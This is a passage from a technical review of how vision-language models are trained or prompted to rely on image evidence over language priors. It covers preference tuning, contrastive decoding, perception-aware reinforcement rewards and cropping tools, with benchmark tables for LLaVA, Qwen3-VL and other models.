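Pairs that differ only in the image prevent this. *OViP* (2025) keeps the question and answer fixed and trains the model to give the answer a higher probability with the right image than with the wrong one. *a* cancels, so the gap becomes *e*(blue, blue banana) − *e*(blue, yellow banana). The model could still widen this gap by making "blue" less probable for the yellow banana without making it more probable for the blue one. *OViP* therefore also trains on ordinary pairs of answers, and includes the answer's probability without an image to keep the model's outputs reasonable.

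The wrong image should differ from the original only in what changes the answer. *AdaViP* (2025) creates it by removing important objects from the picture, but this risks teaching the model to recognize traces of editing. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* adds that nobody can faithfully edit an enormous microscope slide, and that substituting a similar slide from a database may leave the answer unchanged.

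A related method keeps the image and uses the model's own image-free answer as the rejected answer in preference tuning. *BTS* tests this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with extra weight on words that the model could predict without the image. Accuracy fell on two of POPE's three splits, and CHAIR scores did not change significantly. The extra weight averaged only 3%, so the training was close to ordinary preference tuning. The two answers also still differ in wording, which leaves the first bracket open.

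*BTS* is useful because it compares training and contrastive decoding on the same model, with the same greedy baseline. On the adversarial split, greedy decoding scored 83.6%, while contrastive decoding scored 84.5% when the contrast input had no image and 80.7% when it had a noisy one. In long captions, though, the image-free contrast significantly raised the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image.

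#### What ordinary preference tuning costs

Chen, Yan and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on four sets of ordinary preference pairs, in which both answers respond to the same image. SEED-Bench tests general understanding of images. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 on POPE's adversarial split.

| Preference data | SEED-Bench | HallusionBench | POPE accuracy | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
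|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 39.2% | 83.5% | 76% | 9% |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 57.4% | 38.1% | 77.8% | 58% | 3% |
| BPO (synthetic errors) | 54.5% | 37.9% | 82.7% | 75% | 10% |
| RLAIF-V (AI judgments) | 57.4% | 36.0% | 82.2% | 77% | 12% |
| VLFeedback (AI judgments) | 56.9% | 31.6% | 73.6% | 48% | 1% |

After tuning on VLFeedback, the model almost never answered yes when asked about an absent object, but it wrongly answered no for more than half of the objects that were present. Object hallucination, strictly defined, had nearly vanished, but the model had become worse at reporting what was in the image. Tuning on any of the four datasets lowered scores on SEED-Bench and HallusionBench.

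Preference tuning did help with open questions. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 70% to between 64% and 68%, and scores on MM-Vet, another test with open answers, rose from 23.7 to between 24.4 and 29.7. The same researchers were promoting a rival method, so they may have tuned this baseline less carefully than their own. Even so, the table shows why a lower hallucination rate does not prove that training made a model use the image more.

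### Rewarding dependence on the image

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward when the final answer is correct, so a lucky guess from the question alone earns the same reward as an answer based on the image. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) therefore adds a training term that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output on the real image and its output on a copy with, for example, 60% of the patches hidden. This requires no extra labels, only an extra pass with the masked image during training, and the trained model answers at normal speed.

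This term makes a comparison like the one in contrastive decoding, but during training, and it has a similar weakness in that it rewards any influence of the image, including that of a misreading. Suppose a model gives "five" 90% and "four" 10% on the real image, and 50% each on the masked one. The divergence is 0.37, and it would be the same if the model gave the 90% to "four" instead. Only the reward for correct answers favors reading the image correctly. The divergence also has no upper limit, so a model can increase its reward by making its two outputs wildly different. The method penalizes high entropy to prevent this, because performance can collapse without the penalty.

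Later methods try to reward the right kind of dependence on the image. *PRPO* (2026) points out that a large divergence may mean that a model is brittle rather than using the image well, so it also measures how much the output changes under tiny disturbances that preserve the content. *CPPO* (2026) compares two altered images, one that has lost the relevant information and one that has kept it, and applies the loss only to words that depend on perception. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) also measures dependence word by word, using the divergence from the model's text-only prediction.

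*DeFacto* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a model uses the relevant part of the image. It trains the model on the full image, a copy with the relevant region hidden, and a copy with an irrelevant region hidden. An answer that changes only when the relevant region is hidden is better evidence that the model relies on the image than one that changes when either region is hidden. A higher score after this training could still come from better general reasoning or perception. To show that the image now outweighs the prior, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the added training term, then compare how often each version gives the prior's answer when the image contradicts it.

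### Cropping and zooming

Some models can request an enlarged crop while they reason. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six open models on benchmarks about small details in images. They ran each model without crops, then with them, and finally with crops secretly taken from a random part of the image. These are the accuracies on VisualProbe:

| Model | No crops | Requested crops | Random crops |
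|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 42.9% | 42.9% | 44.2% |
| Thyme | 43.7% | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 29.7% | 37.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.9% | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.9% | 48.6% | 11.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 33.7% | 55.0% | 2.4% |

Mini-o3 and the Qwen models clearly used what the crops showed. Their accuracy collapsed with random crops, but this overstates how much they relied on the crops, because they often detected that a crop was wrong and kept requesting new ones until they ran out of attempts. When the researchers forced them to answer at that point, accuracy was still well below normal.

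Cropping raised Thyme's accuracy by about 3 to 6 points on all five benchmarks, but replacing the crops with random ones changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the content of the crops, perhaps the extra reasoning around them. Even Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its crop requests on another benchmark, V*, when the right answer was already more than 95 percentage points ahead of the next-best answer.

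Cropping can also lead to wrong answers. In some runs, the model repeatedly enlarged irrelevant regions and then incorrectly answered questions that it got right without crops. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, cropping lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 54.7% to 51.0%. The extra reasoning and images also use many more tokens.

These benchmarks test whether a model can find small details but don't test whether it can overcome a prior. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) paired normal images with altered ones, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the normal images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking the question, so these figures measure performance under a stress test rather than in ordinary use.

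Sun and colleagues then supplied crops, enlargements and outlines of the altered part. They checked that the views of everyday subjects showed the right region, so this is a best-case test of whether a closer look helps. Crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they had little effect on several of the six open models or made them worse. Evidently, seeing the relevant part clearly is not always enough. Qwen3.8-27B likewise kept counting four rings in the five-ringed Audi logo, even with a finer view.

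A crop also removes the surroundings. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) calls this a trade-off and warns that a method relying on one object detector fails when the detector picks the wrong region. In Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments, cropping to the contradicting object made most models follow the image less often. Cropping should therefore help most when the model can't make out a detail, and much less when it recognizes the detail but discounts it.

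No published test seems to compare these kinds of remedy on the same model and conflict items. Most results for FADE, route gating and preference tuning come from LLaVA-1.5, while studies of cropping used newer models, some of which learned during training to request crops. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a practical choice for a direct comparison, since researchers have already tested FADE, visual contrastive decoding and cropping on it separately.
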